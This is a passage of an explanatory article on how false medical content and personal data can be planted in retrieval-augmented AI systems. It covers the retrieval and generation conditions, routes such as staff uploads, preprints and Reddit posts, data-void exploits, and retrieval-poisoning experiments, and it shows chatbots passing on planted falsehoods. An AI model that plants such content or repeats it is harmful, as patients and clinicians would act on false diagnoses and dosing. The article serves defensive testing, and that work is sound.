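# Planted false medical content and personal data in retrieval-augmented AI systems

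## What a retrieval-augmented system does and what it means to plant content in it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a computer system looks up documents relevant to a question and gives them to a large language model, an AI program that writes text, to answer from. The system searches a collection called its knowledge base, which in a hospital may hold treatment guidelines, textbooks, drug information and patients' notes. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) recommends RAG as a way to reduce unsupported claims, because it ties answers to a set of approved sources and shows the reader where they came from. The method also leaves the model itself unchanged, so a hospital can update its assistant by replacing a document.

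For the same reason, anyone who can add a document may be able to change the answers. A planted document is one that someone adds to a knowledge base, or to a source that feeds it, in order to change the answers. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025) point out in *RAG Security and Privacy* that this person needs no control over the language model or the search software.

### One question, from the documents to the answer

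Suppose the fictional Northmere Hospital runs an assistant for its staff. Mara Lind, a surgeon there, asks it how long before an operation a patient should stop taking orvexaban, an invented blood thinner. The interval in Northmere's guideline is 48 hours.

Before Lind types anything, software cuts every document into short passages, or chunks. In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, researchers cut 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus statements into chunks of at most 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with a 20% overlap. Where the cuts fall affects the answers. *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* tested one system on thirty real questions about recovery from nose surgery, varying only the way it split its documents. Splitting by meaning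 gave the best results, with half of the answers fully accurate, and cutting at fixed lengths gave the worst. The model receives only the chunks that match a question, so a false sentence on page 30 of a long document can affect an answer only if its chunk is one of them.

An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. *CDTD-Agent*, a study of a diabetes system, used embeddings of 1,024 numbers. The system's developers also stored the source's title, section and citation with every chunk, so a reviewer can trace an answer to a document.

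When Lind submits her question, the system embeds it too, though some systems reword it first. The cardiology researchers had each language model rewrite the question to improve the search, so the system compared the documents with a different text from the one it had received. Anyone testing such a system needs to log both versions.

The retriever is the component that ranks the chunks by how well they match the question. A common measure is the inner product of the two embeddings:

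sim(q, p) = E(q) · E(p)

Here q is the question, p is a passage, E turns either of them into an embedding, and the dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. For example, with embeddings of only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and the guideline chunk at (0.6, 0.8) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A chunk about hospital parking at (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Cosine similarity, the measure in *CDTD-Agent*, also divides by the lengths of the two embedding vectors, so only their direction affects the score.

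Many clinical systems combine this search by meaning with an older search by shared words. The assistant in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* ranks chunks by a combined score and passes on the top 20. Some systems add a reranker, another model that reads the question together with each candidate and reorders the list. In *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026), the reranker scores up to 30 candidates from each kind of search and keeps ten. Reranking can change the order considerably. In a test of 25 biomedical questions in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), only 10 of the 25 passages ranked first after reranking had been in the top three before it, and at least one had been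 sixteenth.

The system sends the k highest-ranked chunks, known as the top-k, to the language model along with the question. The operator chooses k. *Evaluating RAG Configurations for Clinical Information Extraction from EHR Notes*, a study of aged-care records, compared values of k from 1 to 20. Northmere's assistant uses three. All three chunks contain the 48-hour interval, and the model answers "48 hours".

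*Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* states that if the right document does not reach the model, the model cannot make up for it by writing well. Operators often make the model depend even more on the retrieved documents. For example, the prompt in the study of clinical notes instructs the model to answer only from the text provided, and otherwise to return "Insufficient information". This is a sensible precaution against invention, but it may also remove a safeguard, since a model that follows the instruction cannot use its own medical knowledge to overrule a false document.

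### The two conditions a planted document must meet

Now suppose a tester adds a page giving the interval as 12 hours to an isolated copy of Northmere's knowledge base. The ranking for Lind's question changes as follows, using invented scores.

| Chunk | Interval | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northmere surgical guideline | 48 hours | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| Planted page | 12 hours | 0.81 | none | 2 |
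| Orvexaban product information | 48 hours | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
| Anaesthesia checklist | 48 hours | 0.74 | 3 | 4 (outside the top-k) |

The planted page reaches the model because its score is higher than 0.74, the score of the chunk that previously held third place. A larger k would lower the bar, though it would also let in more genuine material. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, named this requirement the retrieval condition. In their notation it is

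P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ)

where P is the planted document, Q is the target query (the question for which someone planted it), D is the original knowledge base, Γ is the set of planted documents, and this E stands for the top-k that the retriever selects from both together. In a system with a reranker, the list that counts is the final one.

Retrieving the planted document doesn't guarantee that the model will use its answer. The model now has two chunks with 48 hours and one with 12, and it may well still answer 48. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's intended answer after receiving the planted document. Zou and colleagues built their attack around a simpler version, in which the planted text produces that answer when it is the only text the model has. They reasoned that such a text is also more likely to produce the answer when the model has other texts too. It can still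 fail in that setting, so a defender who tests a document alone will probably overstate the danger. A realistic test includes all the top-k chunks.

A document can easily meet one condition and fail the other. A page that merely repeated Lind's question would rank very high and contain no answer. A persuasive false paragraph about orvexaban, buried in a chunk about pharmacy stock, might convince the model if it ever arrived, which it probably would not. If the planted document has no effect unless the retriever selects it, the chance of success is a product:

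P(answer changes) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes, given retrieval)

A page that reaches the top-k in 80% of trials, and changes the answer in half of those, succeeds in 40%.

Research on planted content began with retrieval. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) altered passages token by token until each passage's embedding was close to those of many questions. Retrievers returned these passages even for questions not used to make them. But most of the text was unnatural, and Zou and colleagues found the passages ineffective at making a language model give a chosen answer. Their own 2024 work targeted both retrieval and the answer. Medical studies have appeared since that year, and *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers systems that retrieve images as well as text.

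Researchers report an "attack success rate", the share of trials in which the planted document has the intended effect, but they define that effect differently. Arzanipour and colleagues count an attack as successful if the system retrieves any planted document, so a system could have a 90% rate without ever giving a wrong answer. Zou and colleagues count only attacks that change the answer.

### Telling planting apart from its neighbours

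Lind's assistant could answer "12 hours" for several reasons, which need different fixes. Removing the suspect document from the test copy and asking again can help show whether that document is the cause.

| Cause | How the wrong answer arises | After removal of the document |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | Someone added a page with a false interval in order to change the answer | Should return to 48 hours |
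| Training-data poisoning | Someone put the false interval into the text from which the developer trained the model | There may be no document to remove |
| Prompt injection | A retrieved document contains a hidden instruction to answer "12 hours" | Should return to 48 hours |
| Honest error | An editor mistyped the interval | Should return to 48 hours |
| Invention (hallucination) | The model produces a plausible number that is in none of its sources | There is no document to remove |

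The main medical evidence on training data comes from a *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues (2025), who corrupted 0.001% of a training dataset with medical misinformation. As Artsi and colleagues report, harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. A hospital that chose its model by those scores would have had no warning. The attack was cheap and technically simple. About 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources. Alber's team also built a defence that checks a model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a structured map of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful.

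Those figures do not apply to planted documents. The misinformation in Alber's study became part of the model during training, so Northmere could empty its knowledge base and still get the false answer. Zhong and colleagues stress that planting is different because it changes only the searchable collection and leaves the trained components as they were. In its catalogue of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly separates control over training data from control over "resources", meaning documents or web pages that a system reads while in use. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, counts as training. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* examines fine-tuning attacks in medicine.

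Planted content is harder to separate from prompt injection. A planted page makes a false claim about the world, whereas an injected instruction is a command to the model. In *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) warn of such commands in web pages and clinical notes, and consider them often a more pressing risk for deployed retrieval tools than poisoned training data. Yet NIST classifies knowledge-base poisoning as indirect prompt injection, because both depend on control over what the system reads. An incident report that uses NIST's categories may therefore describe a planted guideline as an injection. The difference still matters for screening, because a filter that looks for commands will miss a false interval written in ordinary guideline prose.

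Honest errors can be even harder to distinguish, because the text may be identical. The cardiology knowledge base held guidelines and consensus documents dated from 2012 to 2024, and a collection with that range can easily contain advice that a later edition has replaced. A correct source can also mislead. Artsi and colleagues give the example of "OD", which means once daily in Britain and the right eye in North America. A planted page differs from a mistaken one in the purpose of the person who added it, and a reviewer has to look for evidence of that purpose in the document's history. The effect on the patient is the same, so the repair should not wait until the reviewer has established the purpose.

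A model can invent false content without a faulty source. Artsi and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, summarized 100 emergency visits and hallucinated in 42% of the summaries. In some cases it filled in blacked-out text, for instance by adding a headache. Retrieval reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Patil and colleagues note that a system can miss the relevant document or cite one that supports the claim only weakly. A citation below a wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of planting until someone has opened the document and found the claim in it.

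### False diagnostic content and personal data

False diagnostic content is planted text or images that misstate a disease, its signs, its severity or its treatment. The 12-hour page is an example. It names nobody, and it could affect every patient at Northmere who takes orvexaban.

Personal data is information about an identifiable person, whether true or false. Someone might plant a page alleging that Mara Lind had lost her licence, or one with her real home address. Checking the knowledge base against medical references would catch neither page, because neither contains a medical claim and the second is true. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used invented examples of both personal details and diagnoses in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*.

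A record about a patient can be both false diagnostic content and personal data. Suppose a planted note falsely states that Tomas Reil, a fictional patient, has severe kidney disease. The note is false diagnostic content because a doctor who relies on the assistant's summary may choose the wrong drug or dose for him. It is also personal data because it attaches a diagnosis to a named man, and it can harm him even if nobody bases his treatment on it. The opportunity to plant such a note exists wherever a knowledge base includes patient records or staff notes, and Arzanipour and colleagues expect some private knowledge bases to include them.

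Such a note is difficult to catch with tools made for checking guidelines, because its description of severe kidney disease may be accurate. The false part is the claim that Reil has the disease, which can be disproved only with information from his test results, his doctors or Reil himself.

Planting a record also differs from leaking one. Arzanipour and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that receives a general question about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes details from a particular patient's confidential file in its answer. That file belongs in the knowledge base, and the assistant's mistake is showing its contents to the wrong person. Reil's false note should not be in the knowledge base, and if access to it were restricted, his own doctors would still see the wrong diagnosis.

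## Finding out who can add documents, and what has already been planted

Before the 12-hour page or Tomas Reil's false note can affect anyone at Northmere, someone has to add it to the knowledge base. Researchers have paid less attention to this step than to what follows it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, point out that studies of planted documents generally assume the attacker can write to the collection, which they consider often unrealistic when the collection is private or curated. Instead of assuming, an operator can list who has write access to what.

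### Listing the routes

The list of who can add documents should start from the index, because a written policy describes only what the hospital meant to include. If the system stores a source with every chunk, a reviewer can export the source labels, count the chunks under each, and find an owner for any label that nobody recognizes. The reviewer then traces each source to the people who can change it. At Northmere, the label "surgical guidelines" refers to a shared folder that 340 staff accounts can change, including one used by a scanner that saves every incoming fax there.

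For each route, the reviewer records who can add text, who checks it, and how soon the assistant can find it. The first six rows of the table below describe public sources in general, and the last two describe the fictional Northmere.

| Route | Who can write | Who checks | How soon it becomes searchable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | Anyone whose manuscript the journal accepts | Editors and reviewers | On publication, often months after submission |
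| PubMed | Nobody directly | The journals, and the library that selects them | After the journal publishes |
| Preprint servers | Anyone who submits a paper | The server's screeners, without peer review | Two days and 11 days in one documented case |
| Wikis | Almost anyone | Other editors, mostly afterwards | At once on the site, later in search engines |
| Forums | Anyone with an account | Moderators, mostly afterwards | At once on the site, later in search engines |
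| A new web page | Anyone with a website | Nobody | Within 48 hours in one experiment, if the owner submitted the page to Google |
| Northmere staff uploads | 340 account holders | Nobody | The next morning |
| Northmere drug-information feed | The supplier's editors | The supplier | The following Monday |

These times end when the source itself becomes searchable. A knowledge base that copies a journal archive once a month adds a delay of up to a month, while an assistant that searches the live web adds none. The reviewer should also note whether later edits to a source reach the system, since a page that was harmless when checked can change the next day.

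There is little published research on staff uploads and supplier feeds, but an operator can test them directly. In an isolated copy of the system, the reviewer sends a harmless document containing a made-up word through each internal route, then searches for the word at intervals. The Northmere entry for staff uploads came from such a trial, in which the word turned up the next morning although no one had approved the document. Public sites are unsuitable for this test because a test page there could mislead real readers. If an assistant saves its conversations, users can also add text to the system by talking to it.

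### Can anyone write to PubMed?

Nobody can post an entry directly to PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's public search service for biomedical literature. The library selects the journals and other sources that it indexes, so an attacker must first get the text into one of them.

The protection this gives depends on the least careful journal in the index. In 2025 the journal *Medicine* published a case report of "ectopia cordis interna" in a man with no symptoms whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. Critics believed that the report's images came from a 2015 satirical paper about a condition of the same name. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a site that follows corrections to the scientific record, the journal retracted the report that August along with five other articles that shared authors with it, and none of the six had been cited.

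The number of articles also matters. Ernst (2026) reports in *Cureus is a very strange journal* that the medical journal *Cureus* published about 50,000 papers in 2025, or some 137 a day. Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science index, has since removed *Cureus* from its list of journals. The removal does not affect copies of the articles that hospitals or software companies downloaded earlier.

An attacker doesn't even have to write the article. A careless citation by somebody else is enough, and *Cureus* published one in 2024.

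### Bixonimania, from a blog post to a medical journal

In April 2026 Chris Stokel-Walker reported in *Nature* that leading chatbots had presented an invented eye condition, bixonimania, as real. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had made it up with her team. In early 2024 they published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on the *Nature* report. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the aim was to show students, most of them in medicine and psychology, how a passing mention of a condition can become an established disease in a language model's answers.

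At first glance, the preprints looked like research. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), credited to the fictional Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, described a rare disorder that turns the eyelids pink. It linked the disorder to blue light and estimated that it affects about 1 in 90,000 people. *Bixonimania* (2024), credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, then reported a supposed randomized trial.

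The papers contain many obvious signs that they are fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and his university and its city do not exist. The second paper's title includes the phrase "an r-BS design". At least one of the papers includes an explicit statement that all of it is made up. The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab and list the Sideshow Bob Foundation as a source of funding. The condition's name is also wrong for an eyelid complaint, because doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions.

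Chatbots treated bixonimania as real anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named the condition, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the first suggestions were conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses.

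The falsehood then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In November 2024, *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, a study of 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), a real condition that darkens the skin around the eyes. A passage about screen time describes bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cites the second preprint.

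That one sentence is more dangerous to a retrieval system than the preprint behind it. An attentive reader or a screening program might have caught the preprint because of its jokes, but the sentence in *Cureus* is serious clinical prose with a reference number. It also sits among statements about eye strain and screens, so its chunk would match questions that a person with sore eyes might ask. The article entered PubMed Central, the National Library of Medicine's free archive of full texts, but its abstract does not mention bixonimania. A knowledge base built from abstracts would therefore have missed the sentence, while one built from full texts could have included it. "We use PubMed" is too vague an entry for the list of routes because it doesn't specify whether the system takes in abstracts or full texts.

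Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real, but she does not describe comparing their answers before and after it. *Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. The preprint server withdrew the second paper on 10 April, 23 months after posting it, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". It has also taken down the first. The server had posted the first paper 11 days after submission and the second after two days.

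It is unclear whether the falsehood reached the chatbots' answers through web search or training. Osmanovic Thunström mentions both the large web archive from which developers build training data and the chatbots' live access to the internet. She describes no test with web search switched off, which would have helped to tell the two apart. The dates suggest that the earliest answers came from search. The first preprint went online on 26 April 2024 and the chatbots were repeating the condition that same month, whereas a developer normally needs months to collect text, train a model and release it. Later answers could have come by either route. The case is therefore good evidence that planted medical text can get through preprint screening and journal review, but weaker evidence about retrieval.

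### Promotional posts on health forums

Osmanovic Thunström's team had to publish new pages and hope that software would find them. An attacker can instead add a sentence to a forum or wiki page that search engines already rank highly.

Sellers of health products appear to be planting posts on Reddit to influence chatbots' answers. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community that discusses supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) adds that members may now discuss these subjects only in weekly threads. The moderators said companies were using the community for "AEO", or AI-engine optimization, the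 practice of writing text so that chatbots will pick it up, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* includes an example from one moderator. Someone who seemed to be an ordinary member asked for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app. Once the thread had replies, the poster edited the original message to add a link to the app, so a check at the time of posting would not have caught the link. The moderator believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

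Reddit responded that it has been detecting manipulation for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. TechSpot quotes a moderator who was particularly concerned about preventing "actual physical harm". All of this is evidence of attempts to influence chatbots and of the burden on volunteers, but it doesn't establish how often the attempts succeed.

In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open deep-research agents, which run many web searches for one question and write a report with citations. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were from sites where users write the content, and Reddit supplied more than half of those. Among commercial systems, user-written sites made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research.

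The same pages also kept coming back. To measure this, the researchers used a page's recurrence:

ρ(u) = (questions for which the system retrieves page u) ÷ (all questions asked on the topic)

If a web-searching assistant retrieved one forum thread for 9 of 20 questions about stopping blood thinners, the thread's recurrence would be 0.45. A reviewer can compute this from the search logs and put the editable pages with the highest recurrence at the top of the list. Recurrence measures how often the assistant retrieves a page, but not whether the page changes its answers.

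The team simulated the attack without changing any live web pages. Its software intercepted search results before they reached the agent. For each topic, it added a recommendation of about 13 words for an invented product or business to the user-written page retrieved most often. The altered text reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the system. In those runs, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented product or business. The attacker did not need to know the user's exact question or which searches the agent would run.

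After the r/biohackers reports, the researchers repeated the simulation with 460 questions adapted from posts in supplement communities. This time the planted text recommended a compound that doesn't exist. The planted text reached the agent for 21.5% of the questions, and the agent mentioned the compound in 46.5% of those cases, so about one question in ten produced a report that named the fake compound.

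That figure applies to unusually vulnerable questions. The team kept only questions about compounds with little or no authoritative evidence and ran them on the most susceptible of the three systems, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The earlier set of 176 included ordinary questions about supplements for weight loss and muscle growth, for which the agents seldom returned to the same user-written pages and the planted text almost never got through. The researchers suggest that for weight loss, pages from health authorities and similar sources filled the results.

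The simulation also left out moderation, which might have removed a real post before any search engine indexed it. But moderation can be slow. Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese Wikipedia editor whose hundreds of fake articles on Russian history went undetected for more than a decade.

### Data voids

Data voids explain the gap between the two sets of supplement questions. A data void is a subject with little or no reliable material, so one planted page can dominate a search. Suppose a patient tells Mara Lind that he takes zelquorin, an invented herbal capsule, and she asks Northmere's assistant whether it affects bleeding. The knowledge base contains nothing about zelquorin, so the three best matches are general passages on herbal medicine, with scores of 0.52, 0.49 and 0.47.

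A void makes both the retrieval condition and the generation condition easier to meet. A planted page about zelquorin needs to score only a little over 0.47 to reach the model, while the planted page about orvexaban had to beat 0.74. Once the zelquorin page reaches the model, there is no other text about the capsule that could contradict it.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested this on the live web. They drafted 90 false claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, and discarded any that might do harm or already had coverage, which left 56. They published one web page for each claim and asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about it. Each model received neutral, excited and sceptical versions of the question, which produced 504 responses. Before publishing the pages, the team had tried 23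 of the questions on ChatGPT. Its answers denied 17 of the claims and related the other six to existing ideas.

The researchers created the voids in five ways, and a medical reviewer can use the same five to look for gaps:

- **A current event.** One page tied a hair tool that supposedly cures headaches to the 2026 CES electronics show. Eight of the nine responses cited it.
- **A newly coined term.** "Microbiome Boost Therapy" got its page cited in five of nine.
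- **An outdated term.** A page about "dropsy", an old word for swelling caused by fluid, appeared in six of nine.
- **A new name for a familiar idea.** Six of nine responses cited a page that renamed informed consent the "Procedural Risk Acknowledgment Protocol".
- **A loaded question.** No response used the page claiming that governments relocate people with 5G towers.

Planted content appeared in 31% of responses. Nearly all of these both used the content and linked to the page, while a few did only one. The content appeared most often when the page was tied to current events and least often when the question was loaded, perhaps because conspiratorial wording makes the models more cautious. The website that hosted the page had the largest effect.

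| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domain more than six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| A new site, submitted to Google by hand | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| A new site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Google indexed the pages in the first two rows within 48 hours. The team saw AI companies' crawlers visit the older domain after ten days, and collected the responses for the analysis on day 25. A planted page on an established site can therefore become usable within a month, probably sooner. The whole study cost $1,080. Restricting an assistant to older, established domains would exclude the two cheaper options but leave the one that worked best overall.

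Of the 149 responses that cited or used planted content, only 40 (26.8%) expressed any doubt about it. They did so more often when the question was sceptical (41%) than when it was neutral (16%), but sceptical questions made no reliable difference to whether planted content appeared. The 31% figure includes answers with a warning and answers that only listed a link, so it overstates how often a user would have been misled. The models passed on planted content without any warning in 109 of 504 responses, or about 22%.

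All these rates also depend on Guerra and colleagues' assumption that someone had already primed the user to ask, for instance by praising a little-known supplement in a parents' forum and urging others to look it up. Their test question was of the type "Is Ulvexa safe for my kids?", where Ulvexa is an invented supplement, and never "What supplements are safe for my kids?" A page in a void has no competition only when the search contains its unusual words, and a person who has never heard those words won't type them. The priming happens outside the model, in conversations, messaging groups or news reports, so the researchers left it out of the experiment.

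To estimate the danger to a population, an operator would have to multiply the study's attack success rates by the share of people who ask in those terms, which the study did not measure. That share may not be negligible in a clinic, because patients arrive with names they have read online and clinicians look them up. The attack worked slightly better when questions repeated extra phrases from the planted page, with success rates rising from 29–32% to 38–39%.

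### Why well-covered subjects are different

A test that NPR published in August 2026 seems at first to contradict these results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed that it had. In mid-July, NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots with internet access all 30 questions.

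On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All of them rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. They challenged falsehoods more often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's failed to challenge falsehoods more than half the time.

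The two studies measured different things, so subtracting one percentage from the other would be meaningless. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it opened correctly, assessed the claim or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion. Guerra and colleagues recorded whether planted content appeared at all, even with a warning beside it.

Their subjects also differed in how much accurate coverage existed. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story in the NPR test, and many of the stories concerned events that news organizations had covered. A chatbot that searched for the monastery could find accurate reports as well as the propaganda. For Guerra's claims, it could find only the false page. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that in his own research, AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones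 scarce. He and other researchers have also found that adding fact-checks to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. Guerra and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2025 study by Alyukov and others, which traced chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked websites to gaps in reliable coverage rather than to the volume of propaganda.

No experiment has yet held the subject constant and varied only the coverage. Guerra and colleagues explain that this would be hard to do fairly, and that planting falsehoods about a subject such as vaccines would raise ethical problems. Still, the supplement simulation, Wack's findings and the Kremlin study all suggest that good coverage offers some protection. That protection isn't complete, since the chatbots in the NPR test fell short on about a quarter of the questions even with fact-checks available.

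Bixonimania is now too well covered to test how an assistant behaves in a void. In 2024, a search for the word led to the team's own blog posts and preprints. Since *Nature*'s report, it also leads to news stories and an encyclopedia entry about the hoax. An operator who wants to run that test today needs a term that nobody has written about.

Northmere can use the assistant's logs to look for voids. For each staff question, the reviewer records the score of the best genuine match and the number of independent sources among the top-k results. One planted page could most easily affect the answers to questions with low scores or only one source. New drugs, rare diseases, supplements and obsolete disease names are sensible topics to check first.

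## Testing whether a planted document is retrieved

An operator who knows who can add documents, and which subjects have little coverage, can test whether a planted document would reach the model. Xian and colleagues ran the largest medical experiment on this, which they released in 2024 and revised in 2025. They tested only whether planted documents were retrieved, not what a model would then write.

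### A test of 225 combinations

The researchers searched three medical collections: 18 textbooks, cut into about 126,000 passages; the clinical reference StatPearls, with about 301,000 passages; and a random sample of about two million PubMed abstracts. They compared three retrievers that search by meaning: Contriever, a general-purpose model; SPECTER, built for scientific papers; and MedCPT, built for biomedicine. The 7,663 questions came from five public test sets. MMLU-Med, MedQA and MedMCQA contain medical exam questions, while PubMedQA and BioASQ contain questions about biomedical research.

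There were five kinds of planted content. One was personal data about an invented accounting student called Bob, including his email address and phone number, and another was invented diagnoses. The other three were false passages on general-knowledge subjects, such as the colour Dutch people wear on their national holiday. With three collections, three retrievers and five question sets, this made 225 combinations.

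Each planted document consisted of a test question followed by the planted content. The researchers searched with that question and counted a success if the document was among the top two results. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates for each retriever and question set across all collections and kinds of content.

| Question set | Average length of a question | Contriever | SPECTER | MedCPT |
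|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 177 tokens | 0.99–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 |
| PubMedQA | 24 tokens | 0.71–0.84 | 0.78–0.98 | 0.89–0.99 |
| MMLU-Med | 63 tokens | 0.80–0.84 | 0.69–0.95 | 0.71–0.85 |
| BioASQ | 17 tokens | 0.58–0.64 | 0.80–0.98 | 0.81–0.99 |
| MedMCQA | 26 tokens | 0.61–0.68 | 0.63–0.92 | 0.68–0.83 |

Reducing k from 2 to 1 would have helped very little. When the researchers counted a planted document only if it ranked first, no success rate fell by more than 0.04, so a planted document that reached the top two was almost always first.

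The subject of the planted content made little difference to whether it was retrieved. Bob's contact details, which have nothing to do with medicine, reached the top two in 59% to 100% of trials, almost the same range as the invented diagnoses. At Northmere, a general question about kidney disease could therefore retrieve a false note about Tomas Reil, even if the person asking has never heard of him.

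Xian and colleagues suggest that the rates for PubMedQA were high because its questions are much longer than the others. But in their own statistics, PubMedQA questions average 24 tokens and MedMCQA questions 26. Length better explains the rates for MedQA, whose questions describe a patient in detail and would make up most of a planted document.

They also conclude that the choice of collection hardly matters. However, 42 of the 50 success rates for Contriever and MedCPT are identical to two decimal places for StatPearls and PubMed. This is unexpected because the collections differ so much in size and content, and it may be a copying error. An operator should test the collection that the system uses.

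### When the attacker does not know the exact question

An attacker is unlikely to know exactly what Mara Lind will type. To allow for this, Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions and searched with the reworded versions, while the planted documents still contained the original questions. They reported results for the textbook collection and three of the question sets.

| Question set | Exact wording | Reworded |
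|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.97–1.00 | 0.86–0.98 |
| PubMedQA | 0.80–0.99 | 0.80–0.98 |
| MMLU-Med | 0.75–0.95 | 0.52–0.85 |

The researchers describe the decrease as slight, which is fair for MedQA but not for MMLU-Med, where one rate fell from 0.84 to 0.54. On PubMedQA, rewording raised Contriever's rates from 0.80–0.84 to 0.92–0.98, and the researchers do not explain why. They published no results with rewording for MedMCQA and BioASQ, the two sets on which Contriever had returned the fewest planted documents.

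They also asked GPT-4 to write 100 questions that doctors might ask, based on MedMCQA. With Contriever and the PubMed sample, the success rate averaged about 0.92, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for the original MedMCQA questions. Realistic questions may therefore be easier to target than exam questions. But the researchers used the same procedure as before, building the planted documents from the questions they then searched with, so the 0.92 does not measure how well an attacker could guess a doctor's wording.

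Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured how much of a query's wording an attacker needs to get a planted document retrieved. They planted five documents for each query and counted the attack as successful if any of them reached the top ten results. For 162 long scientific claims, they gave the planted documents only a few randomly chosen words from the claim, leaving out very short and very common words. The attack succeeded for 39.5% of claims with two words, about a fifth of those available, and for 89.5% with four.

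The health queries averaged only about 2.5 usable words, so two correct guesses often covered the whole query. Clinicians who type short searches such as "orvexaban surgery" may be easy to target for the same reason.

### Why the added text does not spoil the match

A paragraph about an accounting student might be expected to pull a document away from a medical question. Xian and colleagues explain why it often doesn't with a property they call orthogonal augmentation ("orthogonal" means perpendicular). Let f(q) be the embedding of the question and f(p) the embedding of the planted content, and let q⊕p be the two texts joined together. If f(p) is nearly perpendicular to f(q), then

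f(q⊕p) ≈ f(q) + v, where v is perpendicular to f(q)

Adding the planted content moves the document's embedding sideways, and the part that matches the question stays almost the same. The inner product of two perpendicular vectors is zero, so

f(q) · f(q⊕p) ≈ f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ f(q) · f(q)

The planted document therefore matches the question about as well as the question matches itself.

Two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Suppose the question's embedding is (2, 0) and the planted content adds v = (0, 1.5).

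| Document | Embedding | Inner product with the question | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
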